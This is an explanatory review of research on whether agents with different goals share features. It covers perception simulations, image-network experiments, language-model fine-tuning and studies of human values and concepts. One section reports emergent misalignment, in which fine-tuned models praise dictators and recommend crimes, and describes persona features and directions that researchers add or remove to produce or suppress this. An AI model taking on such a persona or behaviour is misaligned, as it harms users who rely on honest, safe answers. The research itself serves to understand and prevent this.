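Berke and colleagues simulated agents with different numbers of payoff functions, building on the simulations that had supported Hoffman. Each agent saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green, and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff. Agents that collected more had more offspring, with occasional mutations. The researchers counted perception as accurate if all the small amounts were one colour and all the large ones were the other. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each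 number of payoff functions. Accurate perception won in 8 per cent of the simulations with one payoff function, 12 per cent with five, a majority with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000.

How much the tasks differed mattered more than how many there were. In a second set of simulations with two tasks, accurate perception won every time when the tasks' payoffs hardly overlapped, 91 per cent of the time when they overlapped by half, and about 10 per cent of the time when they were almost identical.

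In these simulations, even agents limited to one bit tended to agree. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82 per cent of all final agents divided the amounts almost exactly in the middle. However, the payoffs all came from the same random distribution, so these agents are more like people with similarly varied lives than like A and B. "Accurate" is also a very weak standard here, since it requires only one dividing line on one scale.

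The result depends on an agent seeing things the same way whatever its current goal. If perception could change with the goal, each goal could have its own distorted view. Berke and colleagues cite evidence that human vision stays the same across goals, but they acknowledge that this view is controversial and make their argument conditional on it. They also expect the result to fail for a creature that can perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks, because it could devote a separate dimension to each task.

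### What a recoverable model leaves open

These methods are hard to apply to an agent whose values are unknown. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a known world, while Richens and colleagues infer the world from behaviour and a known goal. An observer who knows neither and sees B take the left door may not be able to tell whether B wants food and thinks the food is on the left, or wants shelter and thinks the shelter is there. The method of Letcher and colleagues also needs the agent's Q-values, which nobody can measure directly in a person.

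The environments are also tiny compared with anything a person deals with. Letcher and colleagues have not tested their method on very large finite worlds, and neither their theory nor that of Richens and colleagues covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies a related case in which the agent is not told its task, so whatever it knows about the world must be in its memory.

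A more basic limitation is that the researchers supply the list of situations. If the list consists of squares on a grid, the extracted model will describe movements between squares, whatever features the agent uses internally. Even if only one set of probabilities P fits the agent's values on that list, the agent may divide the world into different features from those the researchers chose.

An agent also need not use the model that can be recovered from it. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. In the Reacher experiment, the researchers extracted the model and used it to plan for new speeds, which the agent had no way to do itself. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, argue that an observer can interpret any agent that regulates successfully as having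 a model, even though research on artificial life has produced many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Having a model in this sense is therefore weak evidence about how the agent works internally.

### Which agents have many goals

People clearly have many goals. Berke and colleagues point out that a person can use the same branch as firewood, a weapon, a walking stick or a splint for a broken bone. They suspect that a dung beetle may have only one use for its ball of dung, and that Hoffman's account may be right about such animals. Among AI systems, a program that only plays chess is closer to the beetle. The clearest case of an AI system with many goals is one that follows instructions, since each new instruction can set a new goal, often with several steps.

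An agent with one final goal may still need many *instrumental* goals, which it pursues as steps toward the final one. If A wants only food, it may have to find a key, open a door and keep the rain out. B may need the same key to get to shelter. So agents with different values have a reason to share features that they don't value for their own sake.

But instrumental goals don't automatically count as extra goals in these theorems. An agent that knows only how much each action contributes to getting food has one set of values, which may leave much of the world undetermined. The key adds a separate constraint if the agent can treat getting it as a goal in its own right. Even then, the agent has no reason to learn about anything that doesn't affect its food. It may learn all about keys and roofs without ever noticing which room is quiet, while a person who rarely thinks about quiet will probably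 still want it the night before an exam.

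## Experiments that change the goal and hold other things fixed

A clean test of the goal's effect keeps the system's design and data the same and changes only what the system learns to do. It also needs a baseline, because two networks with the same goal will differ a little if they start from different random numbers. The comparison of two MountainCar agents, one with position goals and the other with velocity goals, came close to such a test, and the world models extracted from them were almost the same. Most other tests of this kind use image networks because their goals are easy to change. Researchers show two networks the same picture and reward them for different answers.

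### The same images with different labels

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 800,000 images, each combining one of eight shapes, one of ten digits and one of ten colours. They trained pairs of small standard networks (ResNet18) on identical images but varied the labels each network had to learn.

| Task overlap | First network's labels | Second network's labels | Number of classes |
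|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 |
| Half | Shape and digit | Shape and colour | 80 and 80 |
| Half | Shape and digit | Digit and colour | 80 and 100 |
| Half | Shape and colour | Digit and colour | 80 and 100 |
| Full | Shape, digit and colour | Shape, digit and colour | 800 and 800 |

A network that learns only shapes resembles an agent with zero weight on digits. All the networks learned their tasks with average accuracies of at least 98.5 per cent. Networks whose tasks overlapped more had more similar representations, as measured by CKA.

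In other experiments, Li and colleagues kept the task the same and varied how many training images the two networks shared, or increased the overlap in images and tasks together. These experiments also included small language models and networks that compress and reconstruct images. Similarity usually rose with overlap, but on two of the photograph collections, networks that shared fewer classes were more alike when tested on familiar kinds of image.

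The study compared the causes by calculating the mutual information between overlap and similarity, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 for both together. This suggests that a shared task matters more than shared data, but the comparison is rough because the figure for task overlap comes from ResNet18 alone, while the other two are averages over several kinds of model. Mutual information also shows only how closely similarity follows overlap, not how much similarity changes.

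Some increase in CKA was almost certain. If every combination of shape, digit and colour is equally common, a network that encoded only shape and one that encoded only digit would have a CKA of zero, while two networks that encoded all three properties in the same way would have a CKA of 1. The number of classes also rises from about ten to 800 as the tasks overlap more. Networks with 800 classes have to keep more information about each image, which could make them more alike whether or not their tasks match. Comparing two networks that both learned only shape would have helped to separate the effect of task overlap from the effect of the number of classes.

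Li and colleagues point out further limits. The networks were small, the two networks in each pair always had the same design, and the main measure was CKA, which can miss features that account for little of the variance. Shapes, digits and colours are also much simpler than most of what people value. No two networks had opposite goals, and swapping the names of two classes to create opposite goals would be pointless, since a network could adapt by changing only its last set of connections.

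### What happens to features the task ignores

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether a network trained to name one property of an object, such as its shape, also encodes others, such as its colour. They used 100,000 images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained each network to report one of the three properties, then tried to recover the other two from its upper layers with linear readouts.

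Before training, the readouts already recovered all three properties better than chance. In one of the two network designs, they recovered colour perfectly from the last layer before the fully connected ones. Training made the target property easier to read out, unless the readouts already recovered it perfectly, and made the other two harder. The readouts still recovered those two better than chance, so the networks had lost only part of the information about them.

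The effect on similarity was larger. Networks trained on different properties were less similar to each other than to untrained networks. Each task seems to move a network away from its starting point in a different direction. The baseline similarity, between two networks that had learned the same property, also varied. It was 0.62 for shape but only 0.41 for texture, the hardest property.

A second experiment is more relevant to high-level features. As in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the inputs were strings of zeros and ones. In this one, half of each string contained an easy feature and the other half a hard one. When neither feature was perfectly reliable, the networks sometimes relied on the easy one even though the hard one was more accurate. For example, they preferred an easy feature that was right 80 per cent of the time to a hard one that was right 90 per cent of the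 time.

The easy feature was fairly easy to read out even when it was useless for the task. The hard feature could be read out reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful, non-linear readouts did little better. A readout could still recover a single digit from either half of the input about 80 per cent of the time, so the network had kept much of the information needed for the hard feature but had not combined it.

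If high-level features such as "a person is in pain" are hard features, an agent that doesn't care about pain, and doesn't need it to predict anything it does care about, might encode faces and voices but not pain. The networks were tiny and trained on only 256 examples, so the result is only suggestive, but it is the most direct sign in these experiments that goals affect complex features more than simple ones.

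### Where in the network the difference lies

High-level features tend to appear in the later layers of an image network, so the layer where two networks begin to differ gives some idea of which features differ. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to name the objects in photographs. They used the same images, labels and network design but nine different loss functions, the formulas that score a network's answers during training. As measured by CKA, the networks were very similar through most of their layers and differed consistently only in the last third.

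The late layers differed in how much information they kept about variation within a class. Kornblith and colleagues measured this on a scale where 1 means that a network encodes all members of a class identically. Networks trained with the standard loss scored 0.35 and those trained with squared error scored 0.85, although both kinds named about 77 per cent of the objects correctly. The researchers then fitted a linear readout to the last hidden layer to tell different cars apart. It was right 60.3 per cent of the time with the standard loss and 15.3 per cent with squared error.

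This looks like a partial version of merging rooms that give the same reward. The network gets the same score for two cars with the same label, so it can encode them alike, and some loss functions encourage this more than others. The lost distinctions were not hard to recover, since both versions reached about 91 per cent accuracy when the researchers retrained the whole network to recognise cars. However, all the networks had the same goal of naming objects, so the experiment is better evidence about where a change in training takes effect than about what different goals would do.

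*Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) changed the goal much more. One network served as the visual system of a simulated rodent that learned by reinforcement to climb out of a bowl, run across gaps, tap an orb twice at the right interval and forage in a maze. The other networks had the same design and learned from images the rodent had collected. Some learned to predict the reward, the rodent's orientation, which of the four tasks it was doing, or all three. Others learned without labels, either to reconstruct images or to judge whether two images were consecutive.

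In the first layer, many pairs of networks had similarities close to 1, but in the last layer many were near 0. On average, the rodent's network was the least like the others. Yet linear readouts from its last layer could identify the task well, and could recover orientation and reward fairly well. Two networks can evidently have very different representations and still contain much of the same information. (The task was easy to identify, since a readout could do it from an untrained network too.)

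Predicting a reward also seems to require far fewer dimensions than earning it. On average, about 1.3 dimensions accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the last layer of the reward-predicting networks, compared with 22 for the rodent's network. The rodent may have needed the extra dimensions to reach its goals over longer periods. But Lindsay and colleagues studied only one rodent network and did not identify the features that made it different. The low similarity in the last layer therefore does not establish that the networks had different high-level features.

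Some evidence also comes from much larger models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 collections of images. Their representations tended to group by training objective, such as naming objects or matching pictures to captions, but not by design or size. Models trained to match pictures to captions were the most similar to one another. On some collections, such as photographs of flowers, models that did well had similar representations, but on ordinary photographs of many kinds of object, two models could both do well with quite different representations.

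Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models trained with labels or captions learn categories that suit their training but do not carry over well to other images. If this hypothesis is right, the differences are in high-level features. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, because only the models trained on captions had seen the largest collections, and none of those models had learned from the standard collections of labelled photographs. Even so, the comparison makes it harder to attribute the differences between large models to design alone.

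### When the motive changes the experience

Most of these image experiments keep the data fixed, so they leave out the effect of an agent's motives on the evidence it collects. Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, simulated an infant in a room with two balls and a caregiver. If the infant pointed at one ball, the caregiver rolled it over. Pointing at the other made the caregiver throw it around the room, and pointing at the caregiver started a game of hide and seek. The infant received no outside reward and learned to predict what it would observe next.

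The researchers gave different infants different kinds of curiosity. One kind rewarded surprise, meaning large errors in the infant's predictions. Another rewarded uncertainty, measured by how much ten predictors disagreed. A third rewarded novelty, and two more rewarded recent improvement in the infant's predictions.

The infants that sought novelty or uncertainty started one of the caregiver's activities in about nine episodes out of ten, and moved around most of the room. Their world models were also better than the surprise-seeking infants' at predicting what had happened to other infants. The surprise-seekers spent much of their time hitting a ball back and forth between their own arms, which stayed rewarding because they never learned to predict it well.

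The infants all learned to predict in the same way, but their different motives led to world models of different quality. More varied experience doesn't fully explain the difference, because one of the groups rewarded for improvement also predicted well but started activities in only 42 per cent of episodes. Doyle and colleagues measured prediction errors, not features, so an infant with a worse model may still have had the same features as the others. The motives were also all forms of curiosity, and an agent that wanted only food might explore less.

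In a second experiment, all the infants sought uncertainty, but the 
caregiver was willing to respond in anything from 1 to 99 per cent of episodes. Infants with attentive caregivers became better at predicting the complicated behaviour of the caregiver and the balls. Agents with identical values can therefore learn different world models in different surroundings, so a difference between two people's features is not, by itself, evidence that their values differ.

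### Language models trained towards different characters

None of these experiments gives two systems opposing values, but some experiments on language models come closer. Developers train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining, then fine-tune it to behave in particular ways. Two copies that differ only in their fine-tuning share the same design and nearly all their training data.

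In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions that had nothing to do with code. Broad misbehaviour after narrow training is called *emergent misalignment*. The effect largely disappeared when the training presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, so the difference must have come mainly from the intention the examples implied.

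Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what changes inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed a sample of its pretraining text, and got 2.1 million features. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, and checked which features became more active. They added the most promising features to the model's activity, or subtracted them, to see which ones affected its behaviour.

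Ten features had the strongest effects. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions reduced them. The increase in this feature separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other features related to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

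Different training data led to different mixtures of these features. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm and gave more absurd answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. On the main test, only 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, almost eliminated the misbehaviour.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four other models whose weights are public. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Adding single features to aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the likely source of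 these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### Whether the features change or only their use

These results mostly suggest that fine-tuning changed how the model used its existing features. The toxic persona feature existed before the fine-tuning, and activating it was enough to produce much of the same behaviour. This is a little like agent A starting to choose rooms as B would, without having to learn what a roof is. But a persona feature describes who is speaking, unlike "food" or "shelter", so it may work more like a switch between sets of weights than like another property to weigh.

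The method is also better at finding changes in how a model uses existing features than at finding new ones. Wang and colleagues built their list of features before the harmful training, so a feature that first appeared during that training would not have its own entry. They expected the representations to stay much the same because the fine-tuning was brief, and suggested that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one list of features for several models together.

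Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested more directly whether the persona comes first. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read each response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The response was identical both times, so the difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects and found that the main directions of difference overlapped by 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

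Removing the directions for a reckless speaker throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the reckless directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. These results are stronger evidence than a comparison of the model before and after training, because Nadaf identified the directions before the harmful training began.

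However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the method may have blocked learning altogether, not just the spread of that behaviour to other situations. A related method seems to avoid this problem. Casademunt and colleagues removed misalignment directions during training, which reduced emergent misalignment tenfold while preserving the model's performance on its task, according to *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment*, a forum post. Another limitation of Nadaf's study is that it used only one model, which had already learned to follow instructions, so it isn't clear whether the persona came from pretraining or from that later stage.

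Other evidence also indicates that the original model affects the outcome. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

### How similar the fine-tuned copies are

If harmful fine-tuning uses something already in the model, fine-tuning on different harmful data might use the same thing. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this in copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found a "misalignment direction" by comparing one misaligned copy's activity during aligned and misaligned answers. Removing this direction also reduced misbehaviour in copies fine-tuned on different harmful data.

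They also found that a very small change to the model, along only one direction, could also cause emergent misalignment. But this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the main one, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The two had similar effects later in the network, so the copies may be more alike in how they use the information than in how they first encode it. In a later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), the same researchers again isolated a representation of general misalignment and discussed how a model's built-in tendencies affect what it generalises.

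*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) challenges the idea of a common misalignment direction. It compares two copies of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical copy's own direction made that copy behave better, as expected, but removing the code copy's direction from it made it behave worse. Differences in models or training data could explain the discrepancy, but the result shows that copies of one model do not always share an interchangeable direction.

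*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked at attention heads, the components that move information between words. Of the five head locations that contributed most to misalignment, three were the same in every fine-tuned copy. The change therefore happens in partly the same places across copies, but heads in the same place don't necessarily do the same job.

### Why shared pretraining weakens the evidence

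Even perfect agreement between the copies would be weak evidence about agents that learned separately. The copies start with the same weights, and a few thousand examples are very little compared with the text they have already learned from, so it would be surprising if they lost most of their features.

Pretraining also encourages a model to learn features that agents with very different values would use, because predicting what a villain, a nurse or a judge will write next requires keeping track of what each of them wants and notices. The model is therefore more like an agent with many goals than one that cares only about food. Fine-tuning can then make it act more like the villain without having to teach it what villains pay attention to. An agent that had pursued only one goal from the start might not have learned similar features.

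The four models that Vetter and colleagues studied may be more informative, to the extent that they learned separately, but they all learned from human writing. The stories people tell about villains could explain the models' similarities just as well as a general tendency for minds to converge. Researchers could run a better test by training two agents from scratch in the same environment, with opposite weights on something hard to recognise, such as another creature's pain. One agent would learn to prevent pain and the other to cause it, and researchers could then check whether a readout of pain from one also worked on the other. Training a third agent with no reason to notice pain would show whether the feature appears anyway.

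## Whether people with different values share the same concepts

The evidence about people comes from questionnaires and short experiments, because nobody can raise two people to have opposite values and then compare the features they learn. Two people who want different things may put different weights on the same features, use different features, or both. We learn mostly about the weights from surveys of values, and mostly about the features from studies of what people mean by their words.

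### Ten values in a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used account of what people's values have in common. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) defined a value as a goal that applies across many situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. He reasoned that people everywhere must meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going, and he derived ten kinds of value from these requirements.

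| Value | What the person aims for | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
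| Conformity | Not upsetting people or breaking social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping to custom and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The values on the list form a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one wedge. People can usually pursue neighbouring values together, but opposite values tend to conflict. For example, someone pursuing personal success may have little time to help a friend.

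If we treat the ten values as very broad features, the importance a person gives each of them is a weight. The circle then describes how the weights vary together across people. This would help anyone trying to learn a person's values. For example, someone who puts a high weight on novelty probably puts a low one on tradition, so the learner can guess the weight on tradition before seeing any evidence about it.

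### Testing the circle across countries

Schwartz asked people to rate 56 specific values, such as "social justice" and "an exciting life", from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Between 1988 and 1993, he and his collaborators collected answers from 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most were schoolteachers or university students. For each sample, Schwartz calculated the correlation between the ratings of each pair of values and drew a map that put highly correlated values close together. He then checked whether he could divide the map into the ten regions he expected, in the right order.

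All ten values had their own region in only 29 per cent of the samples, or 84 per cent if we include maps in which neighbouring values shared a region. The broad oppositions were more reliable. Openness to change was opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement was opposite self-transcendence in 94. Only ten samples matched the order of the values exactly.

The maps also indirectly test whether people mean the same things by the words. If "social justice" meant something quite different in Brazil and Japan, its importance would probably correlate with that of different values in the two countries. But 44 of the 56 values fell in the expected region in at least three quarters of the samples. A few, including "self-respect" and "healthy", apparently differed in meaning between places.

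A later test, *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021), divided the circle more finely, into 19 values. In it, 53,472 people read short descriptions of what matters to somebody and rated how similar that person was to them. The pooled answers reproduced the expected order exactly. All 49 groups' maps matched the pooled map on one dimension, and 40 matched it on the other. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match on the second.

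Schwartz and Cieciuch also checked whether each questionnaire item was tied to its value equally closely in every group. They take an equally close tie as evidence that the value means the same thing everywhere. Most of the values passed, but power and achievement did not. People clearly distinguished between achievement, wealth and dominance over others in only about half of the groups, and tended to do so less in poorer countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that fine distinctions between types of self-interest may matter less where life is less secure. If they are right, the groups differ in features as well as weights because of people's circumstances.

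### Criticism of the circle

The main criticism of the maps is that the method that produces them is biased towards finding circles. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) used a stricter model, in which the correlation between two values has to fall steadily as the angle between them on the circle grows. They collected 318 tables of correlations, based on 251,239 people, and grouped similar tables into eight clusters. The circle fitted well in three clusters and clearly failed in two. In those two, the values formed only two groups, one combining openness with self-enhancement and the other combining conservation with self-transcendence.

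One of the failed clusters came almost entirely from the European Social Survey, whose short questionnaire can separate only seven of the ten values. The questionnaire can't be the whole explanation, since a cluster that fitted well also came mostly from this survey. Culture doesn't fully explain the results either. The first failed cluster was mostly Eastern European, but other Eastern European samples came much closer to the circle.

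If a society's value ratings don't form the circle, its people may still have the same concepts as people elsewhere. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that if a society's customs include concern for everyone's welfare, people there who value tradition may also value universalism. The weights they give to different values could then vary together in a different way, even if their concepts are the same. People can also disagree about particular cases when the circle fits perfectly. Two people may both rate honesty as supremely important but disagree about whether a tactful lie is dishonest. The circle is good evidence that people in most countries sort goals into similar broad types, but not that they agree on which acts serve those goals.

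### How much priorities differ

Average value priorities are surprisingly similar around the world. Schwartz and Cieciuch measured values on a six-point scale and scored each one relative to the person's own average. In the median group, caring for people close to oneself scored 0.79 above average and dominating other people scored 1.40 below. Tradition varied most between groups, scoring −0.94 or lower in a quarter of them and −0.33 or higher in another quarter. Schwartz and Cieciuch warn, however, that averages from different groups are not strictly comparable.

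*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found more consensus than disagreement between countries in three large data sets, one of which covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. Only conformity seemed a good candidate for a value that members of a culture share and that sets them apart from other cultures. Most of the variation in priorities is between people within a country, so nationality is a poor guide to a person's priorities.

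*Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* treats individuals as differing only in how much weight they give each value. It places 1,523 people from Switzerland and 1,149 from the United Kingdom on a single map of the ten values, with each person closest to the values they care about most. The values formed the expected circle, but this method gives everyone the same map from the start, so it can't show whether some people needed a different one.

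### How many concepts of a penguin there are

Studies of word meanings test more directly whether people share the same features. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States about either common animals or well-known politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about a single animal or politician, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and then answered them all again. People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they were not just guessing.

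The researchers then estimated how many versions of each concept there were. Their method keeps the number of groups small, adding another only if it explains the answers well enough after allowing for people's inconsistency. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two random people had the same version was 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians. The researchers estimated that the wider population has up to about 50 versions of some concepts, using a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed.

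People hardly noticed these differences. When asked how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as them, they typically said about two thirds, almost regardless of the true figure, even when practically nobody agreed with them. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) argues that speakers can coordinate without having the same concepts, which may be why people rarely notice such differences.

However, some of these "different concepts" may be the same features with different weights. A penguin is a bird, like a chicken, and it swims in the sea, like a whale. Suppose one person judges similarity by giving a weight of 0.7 to the kind of animal and 0.3 to its habitat, and another does the reverse. The first will say that a penguin is more like a chicken, and the second will say that it is more like a whale, although both know the same things about penguins.

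A second experiment partly deals with this problem. Another 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or politician. The number of versions was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but disagreed about whether he is interesting. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may have meant different things by "interesting".

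These numbers are easy to overinterpret, because people with different versions of "finch" would still point to the same birds. Marti and colleagues cite a 1973 study in which the linguist William Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places but disagree more about unusual examples than typical ones. A value learner could therefore find near-perfect agreement on everyday cases and still not know where each person draws the line.

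### What political opponents mean by "fairness"

Moral words matter more for learning values than words for animals such as finches, but there is less evidence about moral words. Much of it comes from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) surveyed 2,212 people in the United States about these concerns. Liberals put more weight than conservatives on compassion and fairness, and conservatives put more on loyalty, authority and purity.

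Some participants answered as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. They got the direction of the differences right but exaggerated their size, whatever their own politics. Together with the results on animals and politicians, this suggests that people overestimate both how much others share their concepts and how much their opponents' priorities differ from their own. Asking people what others think would therefore be an unreliable method for a value learner.

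These results show how much each concern matters to people, but not what they mean by it. Suppose £100 is to be divided between two workers, one of whom worked three times as long as the other. One person thinks a fair split is £50 each, and another thinks it is £75 and £25. If both say that fairness is extremely important, a questionnaire that measured only its importance would give them the same score. *Moving Morality Beyond the In-Group* illustrates the fairness foundation with the example of giving everyone an equal chance, which both people might support.

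*Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo* comes closer to testing concepts. Its experiment, with 251 people in the United States, used a set of words to compare liberals' and conservatives' concepts of morality. But the theory behind the experiment concerns which of the five foundations each side counts as moral. The two sides could differ about that and still agree on which acts are fair. A more direct test would have political opponents sort the same acts into fair and unfair before asking them how much fairness matters to them.

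### Rewarding a feature in the brain

People's concepts could differ partly because their values do. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* (Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) studied how this might happen within one person. While a scanner recorded their brain activity, 33 people learned which of two fruits various cartoon characters preferred. The characters differed in colour, mouth direction and stripe angle. In each block of the experiment, only two of these features mattered, and participants had to work out which.

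A learner who tracks all three features has to remember the right fruit for eight kinds of character, but one who ignores the irrelevant feature has to remember it for only four. The researchers fitted both strategies to people's choices and found that most participants tracked all three features at first but only two by the end. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that signals how valuable something is, was more active when people used the simpler strategy. Its activity was also more closely linked to that of the visual cortex when people expected a reward.

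These are only correlations, so the researchers brought back 22 of the participants and artificially attached value to a feature. The participants earned money for making a disc on a screen grow, without knowing that it grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one feature, such as a colour. When they repeated the fruit task, they used the simpler strategy in 123 of 176 blocks (70 per cent) when the rewarded feature was relevant, and in 90 of 176 (51 per cent) when it wasn't.

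This is good evidence that attaching value to a feature makes people more likely to build a simple description of a task around it. But the participants could always see all three features, so the experiment shows a change in which features they used, not which they could recognise. The value also came from small payments over two training sessions, which is very different from caring about fairness all one's life. One of the journal's reviewers thought the sample was small. Another objected to excluding people who had failed to learn enough of the rules, since some of them had chosen correctly most of the time.

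### What a value learner can assume

An algorithm that has to learn the values of a whole population can reasonably start by assuming that nearly everyone shares the same features, which are broad goals such as safety, success and the welfare of friends, but weights them differently. The circle provides a first guess about which weights go together, although the algorithm should be ready to drop it for groups in which it fails.

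For anything more specific than broad goals, the learner should expect people's features to differ too. These differences are systematic, since people give the same answers when asked again and fall into groups. If there are about ten versions of a concept, the learner can combine the answers of people who share a version instead of studying each person separately. Assuming that everyone shares the same version would be wrong for most pairs of people, at least for concepts that vary as much as people's concepts of the politicians.

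How far people agree on one concept is weak evidence of how far they agree on another, so the learner has to check each concept it relies on. It could ask people to classify a range of cases, including some odd ones, before it estimates how much they care. A few questions would probably be enough for "slippery", but "fair" would take many more. The most useful questions would be about cases like the £100 one, where people who care equally about fairness give different answers.

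## Inferring value weights when the features are known

Suppose a person and a watcher both describe the four rooms by food and shelter. The watcher still has to learn how much food and shelter each matter to the person, but this is a far smaller task than learning the person's values from nothing. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine into 1,048,576 kinds of situation. An arbitrary reward function could assign a separate number to each kind, while a linear one has only 20 weights. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), much earlier work on robots relies on this reduction.

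Knowing the features simplifies inference partly because the observer assumes that their weighted values add up. A weighted sum of food and shelter can't describe someone who wants a roof only when there is food to keep dry. Adding a third feature, "food under a roof", would solve the problem, but the observer would have to think of it.

### Two weights from three rooms

The watcher can learn the weights by repeatedly offering the person a choice between two rooms. In the usual model, the probability of choosing a room is proportional to exp(β w·φ), where β says how reliably the person picks the better option. For rooms s and s′, this gives

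ln(P / (1 − P)) = β w·(φ(s) − φ(s′))

where P is the probability of choosing s.

Suppose the person chooses room 2, which has only food, over room 3, which has only shelter, 73 per cent of the time. They choose room 2 over room 4, which has neither, 88 per cent of the time. Then

βw_food − βw_shelter = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

βw_food = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

so βw is about (2, 1), and food counts twice as much as shelter. The watcher can now make predictions about room 1, which was never on offer. The person should choose it over room 2 about 73 per cent of the time and over room 4 about 95 per cent of the time.

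*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a reward is linear in p features, exact comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen options can be enough to recover it. In the example above, three rooms were enough to recover two weights. The options have to vary the features separately, so three rooms in which food and shelter always came together would not be enough.

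Percentages measured from real choices have sampling error. If the percentages came from 100 choices of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.3 for the food weight and 0.4 for the shelter weight. The watcher could be fairly sure that the person wants both, but much less sure that food counts exactly twice as much as shelter.

### Strong wishes and steady choices

We can infer only the product βw from the choices. Weights of (2, 1) with β = 1 predict the same percentages as weights of (0.2, 0.1) with β = 10. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of which room the person will choose, but it matters when comparing people. If somebody else's βw is (4, 2), they may care twice as much about everything, or they may care just as much and choose more reliably. A machine that had to give the last loaf to the person who wanted it more could not use these choices to decide between them.

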